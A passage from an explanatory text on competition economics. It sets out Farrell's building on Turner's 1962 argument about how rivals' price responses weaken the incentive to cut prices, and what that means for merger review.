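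He also objects to the timing in repeated games, where a rival can respond to a price cut only in the next period, when the seller that made the cut can already change its price again. In real markets, a price cut is often still in effect when rivals respond. They may cut their own prices to win back customers, without intending to punish anyone.

To show how such responses affect competition, Farrell builds on an argument that the lawyer Donald Turner made in 1962. Suppose a market has n equal sellers, and one cuts its price and takes customers equally from the others. Each rival then cuts its own price enough to recover a fraction R of its lost sales, taking them equally from all the other sellers. The first seller loses a fraction

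R / (n − 1)

of the sales it had gained. If R is 1, it loses half of them when there are three sellers, about 11 per cent when there are ten and about 1 per cent when there are a hundred. A merger from three sellers to two would therefore greatly weaken the incentive to cut prices, even if nobody had agreed on a price or threatened a price war. A merger from ten to nine would make little difference.

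The 2010 US merger guidelines recognised this kind of behaviour as "parallel accommodating conduct". To predict its effect on prices, an authority would need to know R, but Farrell admits that economists don't have a good way to estimate R or to tell how it varies between markets.
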